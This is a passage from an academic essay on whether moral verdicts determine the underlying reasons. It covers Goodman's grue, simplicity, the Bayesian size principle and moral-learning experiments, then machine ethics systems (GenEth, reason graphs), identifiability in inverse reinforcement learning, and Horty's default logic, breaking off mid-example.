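Dietrich and List suggest admitting only properties that are natural, simple or salient to humans, because an unrestricted list lets us find reasons for any verdicts. This would exclude properties like "being the small slice on this plate". But Nelson Goodman showed in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that it is hard to say what makes a property natural.

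Goodman invented the word "grue". Let's say that a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colours for the emeralds that miners dig up in 2030.

We can do the same with the woman's reasons. Suppose an option has property J if it prevents an injury before 2030, or keeps a promise in 2030 or later. If J is the only property that matters, and an option with J is always better than one without it, then until 2030 she must stay with the child and mislead the violent man, the two verdicts we started from. But from 2030 on, she must leave the child on the wall and keep her appointment.

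Goodman's answer to the objection that "grue" has a date in its definition also works for J. Let M be the reverse property, which an option has if it keeps a promise before 2030 or prevents an injury in 2030 or later. Someone who grew up with J and M could say that "preventing an injury" is the suspicious property, since it means having J before 2030 and M from 2030 on. Goodman's own solution was to rely on the words people have successfully used to make predictions, which include "green" but not "grue". This is close to Dietrich and List's suggestion about salience.

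Naturalness in the physicist's sense would give us the wrong list for ethics. Electric charge is as natural as a property can be, but nobody thinks it matters morally, while promises do matter and depend on human conventions. Salience does better, and it may be more than a convenience. If a moral reason has to be something a person can act on, a property nobody could recognise can't be one. But this argument excludes only properties we couldn't recognise. A list of what people already find salient might still leave out something that matters, such as the pain of an animal that nobody has yet thought could feel it.

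The restriction also doesn't help decide between most of the rival explanations that philosophers care about. "Polite" and "not the biggest on offer" are both ordinary descriptions of a slice of cake, and "treats people as ends" and "makes things go best" are both ordinary descriptions of an act. Excluding any of these would require a moral argument.

### Gimmicks

Dietrich and List cite Peter Vallentyne's 1988 article *Gimmicky Representations of Moral Theories* as an earlier discussion of whether we can rewrite any moral theory so that right acts are the best ones. The word "gimmicky" fits Kukla's rival theory, on which the usual laws hold only while someone is watching, and it may also fit consequentializing and deontologizing.

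One test for a gimmick is whether we can apply the theory without first working out another theory's verdicts. Kukla's rival fails this test, because we have to consult the original theory to find out what we will observe. The theory that God allows exactly the acts that rank highest in structure A also fails, unless its defender has another way to find out what God allows. But Mara and Tom's agent-relative ranking passes easily, because a person could count −3 for each of her own killings and −1 for each of anyone else's without ever having heard of a constraint against killing.

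A theory built to match certain verdicts gets no support from matching them, but this doesn't show that the theory is false. Whether a theory counts as built that way also depends partly on which idea came first. People who had always used agent-relative rankings might think of the constraint as the copy. *Going Algorithmic* shows that the ingredients of consequentializing have some history of their own. In 1942, Moore already held that an act's total consequences include everything that is true afterwards and wouldn't have been true without the act, such as the fact that someone has told a lie. In 1982, Sen used agent-relative value to take account of rights when evaluating outcomes.

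### Support from a theory of value

A more demanding standard requires a theory's account of what is good to have some support besides the verdicts it helps produce. Baumann writes in *Going Algorithmic* that consequentializers need a "tailor-made theory of the good". For example, to match a theory that bans murder absolutely, they give any outcome that includes a murder an infinite negative value.

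This standard can give us a reason to believe or reject a theory, because we have opinions about which outcomes are better, apart from our opinions about what anyone should do. Most of us think it is worse for a landslide to kill two people than one, though nobody chose either outcome. Such opinions count against the infinite value, because if one murder makes an outcome infinitely bad, a second can't make it worse, and most people think it does. Dreier's version, on which no number of other people's killings outweighs one of the chooser's own, avoids this problem because it can still count two killings as worse than one.

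It's much harder to find independent support for the numbers in Mara's ranking. We would need a reason to think that her killing one person is worse relative to her than Tom's killing two. If "worse relative to Mara" is about what she should prefer, people's opinions on this will probably just follow their opinions about whether she may kill. Dreier's example of a woman practising her badminton serve helps a little. She may value the practice as part of what makes her life good, apart from any effect on her fitness, so it isn't strange to count an act among its own consequences. But we still can't tell from this how much Mara's killing should count.

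Baumann defends consequentializers by saying that every consequentialist probably adjusts their theory of the good routinely. That seems right, but it means that other consequentialists may have the same problem. The standard also isn't neutral between traditions. A contractualist would look for support in an account of what people could agree to, so she could fairly object if we required the support to come from a theory of value.

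### Simplicity and Ross's reply

Of the three structures that fit the first two verdicts, C is the simplest, because it counts only injuries. But it also implies that the woman may stay at home after promising to listen to the choir, just because she would prefer to. Many people will think that C's simplicity doesn't justify accepting this implication.

In his 1930 book *The Right and the Good*, Ross argues that it matters more for a moral theory to fit the facts than to be simple. By "the facts" he means the moral convictions of thoughtful people. He is replying to Moore's theory, on which an act is right if it produces the most good. He imagines that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while another act would produce 1,001 for a man to whom he has promised nothing. He thinks it clear that the extra unit doesn't justify breaking the promise. In his own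 theory he accepts a longer list of basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude and not harming others.

Ross can't fault a simpler theory's verdicts if they match his own, but he can ask why we should expect morality to be simple. Physicists can point to successes such as Newton's, who explained the fall of an apple and the orbit of the moon with one law, while moral philosophers have no agreed success like this. If there are several basic duties, a preference for unity will lead us away from the truth.

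A theory's simplicity also depends on how we describe it. Using compound properties, we can redescribe any theory with several values as one with a single value. Dietrich and List call this an artificially gerrymandered "super value" and would exclude it by restricting which properties are admissible. But choosing the admissible properties partly decides whether morality has one basic value or many before we have considered any moral verdicts.

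The best argument that simplicity is a guide to truth comes from statistics. Some of the verdicts we collect are probably mistakes. A theory with enough exceptions can fit the mistakes along with the correct verdicts, and it will then do badly on new cases. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it's a good reason to suspect a complicated theory that fits a small sample perfectly. But overfitting gives us no reason to choose between theories that agree on every case, because their predictions will be equally good.

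Unity does seem to favour one of the two equivalent versions of egoism. In that version, the agent's own welfare always matters, which explains why Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Ben's matters when Ben is. The other version leaves this unexplained, so almost any egoist would probably prefer the first.

 This doesn't help with Kantianism and rule consequentialism, since each already has a single basic principle.

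### The size principle

Bayesian statistics, the theory of how evidence should change our confidence in rival hypotheses, offers a more exact standard. According to the size principle, examples drawn from the cases a rule covers favor a narrow rule that covers them all over a broad one that also does, by a factor that grows with each example.

Let $|h|$ be the number of kinds of act that a rule $h$ covers. Suppose that someone picks $n$ examples at random from those acts, with repeats allowed. If $h$ covers all the examples, their probability is

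$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n,$$

and if $h$ fails to cover any one of them, it is zero. To compare two rules that both cover the examples, we divide:

$$\frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{narrow})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{broad})} = \left(\frac{|\text{broad}|}{|\text{narrow}|}\right)^n.$$

Suppose a child is learning a rule about a window, a fence, a vase and a bicycle. The narrow rule forbids breaking any of them, which makes four kinds of violation. The broad rule also forbids letting someone else break them, which makes eight. The child hears three examples of violations, all of them breakings. These examples have a probability of 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/512 under the broad one, a ratio of 8 to 1. A fourth breaking would raise the ratio to 16 to 1, and ten in all would raise it to 1,024 to 1. Under the broad rule, about half the examples should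 involve letting something get broken, so it would be odd never to hear one.

The child has to combine this ratio with what she believed beforehand. If she thought the two rules equally likely, she should be 89 per cent confident in the narrow one. If she thought the broad rule 20 times as likely, she should still prefer it, at odds of 20 to 8. A single example of letting something get broken would rule out the narrow rule.

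May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates the principle with a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times, and gets less than 6 every time. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but by the formula they are about 459 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one. They are only about six times as likely with the six-sided die as with a seven-sided one, so the principle is much less decisive between rules of similar size.

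### How people learn rules from examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people learn moral rules in this way. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argued that the size principle could explain some moral distinctions that others had attributed to emotion or an innate moral grammar. Psychologists had already used the principle to explain how children learn words.

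The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes the experiments. Participants saw examples of people violating a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. They then applied the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but they applied it to failures to prevent the outcome only when the examples included such failures.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, found that participants needed only one example of an act to infer that the rule covered only acts. The size principle can't easily explain this alone, because if one rule covers four kinds of act and another covers eight, a single example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Participants must already have expected the rule to be about acts. Ayars and Nichols suggest they learned to expect this because most of the rules they knew were about acts.

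The idea also comes from Goodman, who called such an expectation an "overhypothesis". If you have opened ten bags of marbles and found only one colour in each, then a single red marble from the next bag is enough to make you expect the rest to be red. Ayars and Nichols tested whether expectations about rules can change in the same way, in three studies:

- Participants learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing too.
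- Participants learned either one or three rules against allowing an outcome. Those who had learned three were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way.
- Participants read about laws that covered either deliberate acts or accidents. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that experience can shape the expectation, but not that experience first produced it. An innate preference for rules about acts could also change with experience.

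Later work tested the size principle more directly. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, asked 480 adults to work out a rule on an imaginary island of about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video of four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled as breaking the rule. They then judged whether other ribbon-wearers, including members of the other group and a visitor called a Zorg, were breaking it. Each participant did this twice, once with ribbons and once with hats.

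The researchers varied only how much of the population belonged to the group in the video. The table compares participants' answers with what the formula above implies for someone who initially thinks a rule for one group and a rule for the whole island are equally likely.

| Group's share of the island | Ratio in favour of the narrow rule | Confidence the formula implies | Trials in which the participant applied the rule only to that group |
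|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 43% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 19% |

The percentages in the last column exclude the 12 per cent of trials whose answers fitted no interpretable pattern. Participants favoured the narrow rule more when the examples came from a smaller group, but the effect was far weaker than the formula implies, and the results for 50 and 80 per cent hardly differed. Partington and colleagues compared the answers with their own Bayesian model and also found that people inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased learner would.

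A preference for inclusive rules can't be the whole explanation. It would lower the formula's figure from 99.8 per cent to 54 only if everyone started out thinking the inclusive rule more than 500 times as likely as the narrow one. But they would then choose the narrow rule less than 1 per cent of the time when the group made up 80 per cent of the island, and they actually chose it 43 per cent of the time. So the experiment supports the direction of the size principle's prediction but not its strength.

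In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds also considered the size of the group, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of group size.

People also draw conclusions about acts that no example mentions. In the *Unspoken Rules* (2018) experiments, participants who learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was permitted, while those who learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Participants who learned one prohibition and one permission tended to think that other acts were permitted, though less so if an act might be harmful. The first two inferences make sense if a teacher mentions only the exceptions to what is normal.

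### From the teacher's rule to the right one

Even with the size principle, we need to restrict the admissible properties. Suppose the child's three examples were breaking the window, the vase and the bicycle. A rule that forbids just those three acts, and permits breaking the fence, gives the examples a probability of 1/27, more than twice the narrow rule's 1/64. To avoid favoring this odd rule, we have to say it was unlikely from the beginning, which again requires us to decide which rules are natural.

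The principle also assumes that the examples come from the rule. Philosophers usually think of a case instead and ask whether the act in it is wrong. If we ask about three cases of breaking something, both the narrow rule and the broad one imply that all three acts are wrong, so the answers favour neither rule. We would learn more by asking about someone who lets the vase get broken.

When two theories forbid exactly the same acts, their rules are the same size, and the ratio stays at 1 however many examples we collect. The polite guest and the guest who avoids greed leave the same slices on the plate, so we can't use the size principle to decide between their reasons.

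Where the principle does favour one rule, the examples probably came from that rule, but it may be a bad one. Partington and colleagues mention the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. A Mbuti child who heard only about thefts from other Mbuti could reasonably infer this rule, and she would be right about what her elders thought, but she would have learned nothing about whether stealing from villagers is wrong. May makes the same point about Nichols's theory in general, since most of the evidence it describes is about what parents or society count as a violation.

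*Learning social rules* suggests that after learning a rule, we go beyond it by asking what it is for. If a law lets men vote but not women, we can look for a purpose that voting serves for men and wouldn't serve for women. The post argues that any such purpose would seem arbitrary, and could just as well separate people with odd birthdays from people with even ones. Someone could learn the law perfectly from examples without asking what it is for.

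Nichols defends ordinary morality up to a point in his 2021 book *Rational Rules*. According to May, its account protects common distinctions, such as that between doing and allowing, from critics who think they come from crude emotional reactions. But *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues, against similar defences by other writers, that philosophers still have to explain why their intuitions are trustworthy, even if a sophisticated learning system produced them. Nichols also thinks that rules about acts are easier to follow and enforce than rules about everything we allow. This is a better reason to keep such rules, but it depends on their practical benefits, not on how few examples we needed to learn them.

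## What does a machine learn about reasons from moral verdicts alone?

A driverless car or a care robot trained on judged cases will encounter cases that nobody has judged. What it does then depends on which of the accounts that fit the judged cases its training has produced, so the choice between those accounts matters to engineers as well as philosophers. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines that act on moral considerations. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched the field's literature and found 48 such systems.

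### Coded rules and judged cases

*Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports on a May 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, where computer scientists and philosophers compared the two main ways of building these systems. One is to write down rules and have the machine check its actions against them. If the rules are in a logical language, engineers can in principle prove that the machine's reasoning works as intended. But nobody has a complete formal statement of common-sense morality. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, don't settle whether it should spare one person a grave harm or several people a lesser one.

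The other way is to train the machine on a large collection of moral problems with the right answers attached, much as engineers train a program to recognise cancer cells in medical images. Nobody then has to formalise a moral theory. But Fisher and colleagues write that training is slow and error-prone, that engineers may have to repeat it for every new system, and that even moral philosophers disagree about many of the answers. They add that the trained machine may be unable to explain why its actions are moral.

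When people code moral rules into a machine, they choose the reasons before it runs. A learning algorithm trained on verdicts ends up with one of several accounts of the reasons that fit them, whether or not anyone considered which. At the seminar, List presented the reasons structures he had developed with Dietrich as a format for coding moral theories. The participants left open whether a machine has to get right only the "how" of acting or also the "why".

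### GenEth

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that learns from cases but keeps its principles readable. An ethicist first names the features that matter, and each feature creates a duty to increase or reduce it. Each action then gets an integer score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case compares two actions, and GenEth stores it as the ethically preferable action's score on each duty minus the other action's score.

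Their example is a car that can take control from its driver.

| Situation | Preferable action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
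| Driver brakes for a hay bale with a car close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver is about to hit a person and isn't braking | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth extracts a principle from these cases by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. It starts from the principle that every action is at least as good as every other. It then raises the minimum scores that an action needs until the principle no longer allows any wrong choice. If that also excludes a right choice, GenEth adds a separate clause that allows that choice.

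After the first case alone, GenEth's principle is that one action is at least as good as another if its autonomy score is at most 1 lower. The case would fit just as well if the score had to be no lower, at least 1 higher, or at least 2 higher. GenEth uses the weakest of these requirements because Anderson and Anderson want the most general principle that fits, one that also gives provisional answers about untested cases. They reject decision trees, another common method, partly because a tree built from the same cases covers fewer untested ones. Unlike GenEth, the size principle favours the narrowest rule that covers the examples.

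From all six cases, GenEth derives the principle that an action is at least as good as its alternative if at least one of these is true:

- it is better for staying in lane;
- it is better for preventing a collision;
- it is better for preventing harm to people;
- it is better for keeping to the speed limit, and at most 1 worse for preventing harm;
- it is at most 1 worse for staying in lane, for autonomy, for the speed limit and for preventing harm.

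A simple additive structure also fits. If staying in lane and preventing harm each weigh 2 and the other three duties each weigh 1, the preferable action scores higher in all six cases, by 2 to 7 points.

Suppose a driver is keeping to his lane and about to hit a pedestrian, and the next lane is empty. If the car takes control and swerves, it gains 2 for preventing a collision and 4 for preventing harm, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 2 for overriding the driver's autonomy. On the additive structure, taking control scores 4 higher than leaving the driver in control. On GenEth's principle, taking control is at least as good as leaving the driver in control because it prevents harm, but leaving him in control is also at least as good because the car stays in its lane. The two actions tie, so the car may leave the driver in control and hit the pedestrian.

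Anderson and Anderson say that a principle learned from so few cases can't cover everything an assisted driving system might do, and that more cases would refine it. An ethicist could break the tie by entering this case, but someone has to think of it first. They prefer clauses to weights because they had earlier proved that simple weights can't capture every relation between duties. But weights are enough for these six cases, so here the preference comes from the designers rather than the verdicts.

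The features also come from people. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to decide which feature to add or use a finer scale. Dietrich and List's Axiom 2 imposes the same requirement. In GenEth, the hay bale case led to wider scales for collision and harm.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by putting 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with GenEth's answers 123 times out of 140 (88 per cent). About 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases. One of the ethicists was the project's own and agreed every time, while the other four agreed 95 times out of 112 (85 per cent). A majority agreed with each answer. Because the test compares only verdicts, any other principle that gave the same 28 answers would get the same score.

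GenEth can also justify an action by citing the clause that selected it and the cases behind that clause. People can check this justification, which is an advantage over a machine that gives none. But a different principle that fitted the same cases would have justified many of the same actions differently.

### Reasons that act on other reasons

GenEth's duties all count for or against an option. The model that Alcaraz and colleagues use also includes considerations that only change the weight of a reason. An amplifier increases that weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter removes it.

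In one example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your niece is sitting next to you, looking hungry, and you can either eat the cake or give it to her.

| Consideration | Role | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | Reason for eating it | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | Reason for eating it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Reason for giving it to her | 3 |
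| She would enjoy it | Reason for giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy today | Reason against giving it to her | 3 |
| She regrets stealing it | Attenuator of the theft | 2 |
| Your mother releases you from the promise | Undercutter of the promise | 3 |

Without the last two rows, eating the cake totals 4 and giving it away totals 5 − 3 = 2, so you must eat it. Once your mother releases you from the promise, it weighs nothing and eating the cake totals 2. The niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft to 1, so giving her the cake totals 5 − 1 = 4, and you must give it to her.

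Alcaraz and colleagues draw these considerations as a graph, with arrows from each reason to an option and from each modifier to the consideration it modifies. They propose four functions for calculating a reason's final weight. Let $w$ be its default weight, let $a_i$ be the final weights of its amplifiers and $b_j$ those of its attenuators, and let $A$ and $B$ be the sums of the two. If no undercutter applies, the final weight is

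$$\text{additive: } \max(0,\; w + A - B) \qquad \text{multiplicative: } w \times \frac{\prod_i (1+a_i)}{\prod_j (1+b_j)}$$

$$\text{mixed 1: } w \times \frac{1+A}{1+B} \qquad \text{mixed 2: } \begin{cases} w \times (1+A-B) & \text{if } A \ge B \\ w / (1+B-A) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here is what they do to a reason with a default weight of 3 when every modifier weighs 2.

| Modifiers | Additive | Multiplicative | Mixed 1 | Mixed 2 |
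|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attenuator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One amplifier | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Two amplifiers | 7 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Two amplifiers and one attenuator | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The niece example has one attenuator of this kind, so all four functions give the same final weights there, but not in the last row. If the only reason on the other side weighed 6, the additive function and mixed 1 would favour that side, but the multiplicative function and mixed 2 would not.

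### Fitting the weights

Alcaraz and colleagues tested whether a program could estimate the default weights from verdicts. They generated a large random graph with five options, gave its considerations weights between 0 and 5, and made 500 cases by taking random parts of the graph. One of the four functions supplied the verdict for each case. They then discarded the weights, trained a genetic algorithm on 200 of the cases, and tested it on the other 300.

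A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. This one keeps ten candidate lists of weights, each starting with every weight at 2.5. It scores each list by how many training cases the list yields exactly the right set of permissible options for. It keeps the best lists, makes new ones by joining part of one list to part of another, and changes one weight at random in each new list. After 100 rounds, it returns the best list it has found.

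With 50 considerations, the fitted weights gave the right verdict in about 90 per cent of the test cases, and in more than 80 per cent with 100 considerations. This is a good result for 200 examples, because a graph with 50 reasons and no modifiers allows more than a quadrillion different cases.

In another experiment, the algorithm sometimes used a different function from the one that produced the verdicts. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each fitted model got right, averaged over 20 runs with 50 considerations.

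| Function behind the verdicts | Fitted with additive | Fitted with multiplicative | Fitted with mixed 1 | Fitted with mixed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Multiplicative | 94.5 | 92.1 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Mixed 1 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Mixed 2 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 94.6 |

Alcaraz and colleagues expected each function to do best on its own verdicts, but it did worst in all four cases. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, about 2 to 5 points either way, so it would be rash to conclude that a wrong function is better. But anyone who used these scores to find out how the reasons combined would have picked a wrong function every time.

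They welcome how little the choice of function matters, which makes sense for someone who only wants correct verdicts. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know the reasons, because the functions make different claims about how reasons work. Under the multiplicative function, a second amplifier multiplies the effect the first has already had on a reason, while under the additive function it adds a fixed amount. 200 verdicts hardly distinguished the two.

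A learner with the wrong function can partly make up for it by choosing different weights. Suppose a graph contains only reasons and amplifiers that act directly on them. Mixed 1 and mixed 2 then both give a reason the weight $w(1+A)$, which equals $w + wA$. The additive function gives the same result if we multiply every amplifier's weight by the weight of the reason it amplifies. The three functions would then agree on every case in that graph, provided nothing capped the weights. The graphs in the experiment also contained attenuators and undercutters, so this explains only part of the result.

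However, the scores don't show that the models in the table are equivalent. Two models that are each right 93 per cent of the time could give different verdicts on up to 14 per cent of the cases. A larger or better chosen set of cases might well distinguish them.

The scores also don't show that the algorithm found the original weights. With the right function, those weights would have scored 100 per cent, but the algorithm averaged 90.3, so it often ended up with weights that gave some different verdicts. Alcaraz and colleagues report how many verdicts were right, but not how close the fitted weights came to the originals. Some of the original weights could not have been recovered from verdicts anyway. Your mother's release cancels the promise whether the release weighs 0.1 or 5, so no verdict about the cake could reveal the release's weight.

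### What the graph contributed

The algorithm also did surprisingly well with bad data. Its accuracy hardly changed when Alcaraz and colleagues gave each training case a 40 per cent chance of having its permissible options replaced by a random set. They suspected that the graph itself accounted for much of the accuracy, so they skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight.

| Function | Fitted to correct verdicts | Fitted with 40 per cent noise | All weights equal |
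|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 90.6% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 92.6% | 69.1% |
| Mixed 1 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Mixed 2 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 72.5% |

A random guess among the five options would be right at most 20 per cent of the time. The graph therefore accounts for a large part of the accuracy before the algorithm is trained on any verdicts. Alcaraz and colleagues attribute about 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to the fitted weights, but the first and last columns differ by only 22 to 28 points.

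The graph specifies which facts are reasons, which options they bear on, whether they count for or against, and what modifies what. It therefore supplies nearly the whole relevance function of a reasons structure and leaves the algorithm only the weighing to learn. The algorithm could find that a promise weighs nothing, but it could never find that keeping one counts against an option, as the weight of −5 implied in the example of the child on the wall. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that the graph has to come from somewhere else, and suggest professional ethicists as one source. The experiment tests learning from verdicts together with a list of reasons, so it doesn't show what a machine would learn from verdicts alone.

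The noise test is also less reassuring than it looks, because it uses random mistakes and people's mistakes often have a pattern. Random mistakes don't favour any particular set of weights, so they mostly lower all the candidates' scores together. The effect of physical contact that Cushman and colleagues found may be an example of a patterned mistake, and an algorithm trained on their participants' ratings could not distinguish it from a real moral reason.

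### The reward behind the behaviour

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a very similar problem with more mathematical precision. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to maximise its reward, a number that depends on the situation and the action. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from an expert's behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation back to a 1998 paper by Russell. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some simple reasons for this ambiguity. If every action earns the same reward, then any behaviour is optimal, including whatever the expert did. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. And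 two different reward functions may make the same actions optimal in the situations that the expert faced.

The rest of the ambiguity has an exact form, at least in a standard model where the expert chooses better actions more often but not always. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out the theorem, which goes back to work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, let $s'$ be the next state, and let $\beta$ be the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state. Then the reward function

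$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

produces exactly the same behaviour as $r$. The converse also holds, so any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour are related in this way. More data of the same kind can't reduce the ambiguity.

Suppose a robot looks after a patient who is either safe or at risk. If the robot helps, the patient will be safe at the next step, and if it waits, the patient will be at risk. Let $\beta$ be 0.5. Applying the formula to the safety reward, with $\Phi$ equal to −4 for a safe patient and 0 for one at risk, gives the rescue reward in this table.

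| Patient now | Robot's action | Safety reward | Rescue reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Helps | 2 | 0 |
| Safe | Waits | 0 | −4 |
| At risk | Helps | 2 | 4 |
| At risk | Waits | 0 | 0 |

The safety reward depends on whether the patient ends up safe. The rescue reward gives 0 points for keeping a safe patient safe, gives 4 for rescuing a patient from danger, and takes away 4 for letting a safe patient fall into danger. A robot with the rescue reward would lose points overall by endangering patients in order to rescue them, because it would lose 4 points now and gain 4 at the next step, which are worth only 2 today. On both rewards, helping is 2 points better than waiting, whether or not the patient is safe. In Kang's model both robots help 88 per cent of the time, so nobody could tell from watching them which reward they had.

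To get a single answer, researchers need more than the behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the expert's behaviour stand out most from its alternatives. Economists usually stipulate that one action in each state has a known value. If we stipulate that waiting is always worth 0, the theorem returns the safety reward. If we instead assign 0 to helping a safe patient and to waiting when the patient is at risk, it returns the rescue reward. Kang calls such a stipulation a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalisation to select one reward from all those that fit. For an economist who wants to predict choices, this may be a harmless convention. But if the question is whether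 safety or rescue matters morally, the answer comes from the stipulation rather than from the robot's behaviour.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, is designed to learn the answer instead of stipulating it. According to Kang, even in ideal conditions it recovers only how good each action is relative to the others, which we could already infer from how often the expert chooses it. It can separate out the reward itself only under further conditions, for instance that the reward depends on the state alone and that every action has a predictable result.

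Recent work has extended the negative result and made it more precise. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that ambiguity remains even with infinite data, whether a machine learns from demonstrations or from people's comparisons between two courses of action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that rewards can also differ freely in situations the expert has no chance of reaching. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) starts from the set of rewards that would produce the same comparisons and examines which guarantees about the machine's performance still hold despite the ambiguity.

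The parallel with moral verdicts is close but incomplete. These theorems are about underdetermination by all the behaviour in a given environment, so they correspond more to deontic equivalence than to a shortage of cases. A reward function also falls short of an account of reasons, because it assigns a number to helping the patient without specifying which property of helping is the reason for that number. Even if we knew that the robot had the safety reward, we could still ask whether safety matters because of the patient's welfare or because the robot's owner promised to look after her.

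The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that we often don't need a unique reward function, because all the candidates may lead to the same result in the intended use. If the robot stays with the same patient and keeps the same discount factor, either reward will work.

The two rewards can lead to different behaviour in other settings. Cao and colleagues prove that we can resolve the ambiguity if we observe the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. Suppose we raise $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.9, so that both robots give more weight to future rewards. The robot with the safety reward still helps 88 per cent of the time. The robot with the rescue reward helps only 60 per cent of the time, because a later rescue now makes up for most of the penalty for putting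 the patient at risk. An engineer who learned the reward from a short-sighted expert and gave it to a robot that plans further ahead would need to know which of the two rewards it was.

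## Does it help to teach machines the reasons as well as the verdicts?

When a machine acts wrongly, a person can tell it that the act was wrong and explain why. Alcaraz and colleagues gave their program a complete list of reasons in advance and had it learn only the weights. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence instead start with an agent that recognises no reasons and have a judge add them one correction at a time. They write these reasons in a form that a machine can calculate with, which they take from the philosopher John Horty.

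### Horty's default logic

Horty represents a reason as the first half of a default rule, written $X \to Y$. In "if someone is drowning, rescue them", the reason is that someone is drowning, and what it favours is the rescue. Unlike a strict rule, a default rule can give way to another one. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use a version of the logic with three components:

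- $W$, the background facts, including which obligations the agent can't fulfil together;
- $D$, the default rules;
- $<$, a priority order, where $\delta < \delta'$ means that rule $\delta'$ has priority over rule $\delta$.

The order may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

To work out what the agent ought to do, we take a set $S$ of rules that it might accept and test every rule in $D$ against it. A rule is binding relative to $S$ if it meets three conditions:

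- It is triggered: its premise follows from $W$ together with the conclusions of the rules in $S$.
- It is not conflicted: $W$ and those conclusions don't contradict its own conclusion.
- It is not defeated: no triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, given $W$, rules out its own.

If the binding rules are exactly the rules in $S$, then $S$ is a "proper scenario", a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept. The agent's obligations are the conclusions of those rules. Some situations have more than one proper scenario.

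### One correction, worked by hand

Baum and colleagues apply this logic to a reinforcement learning agent in a small grid world. The agent has to carry a package across a river on a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, that person falls in too.

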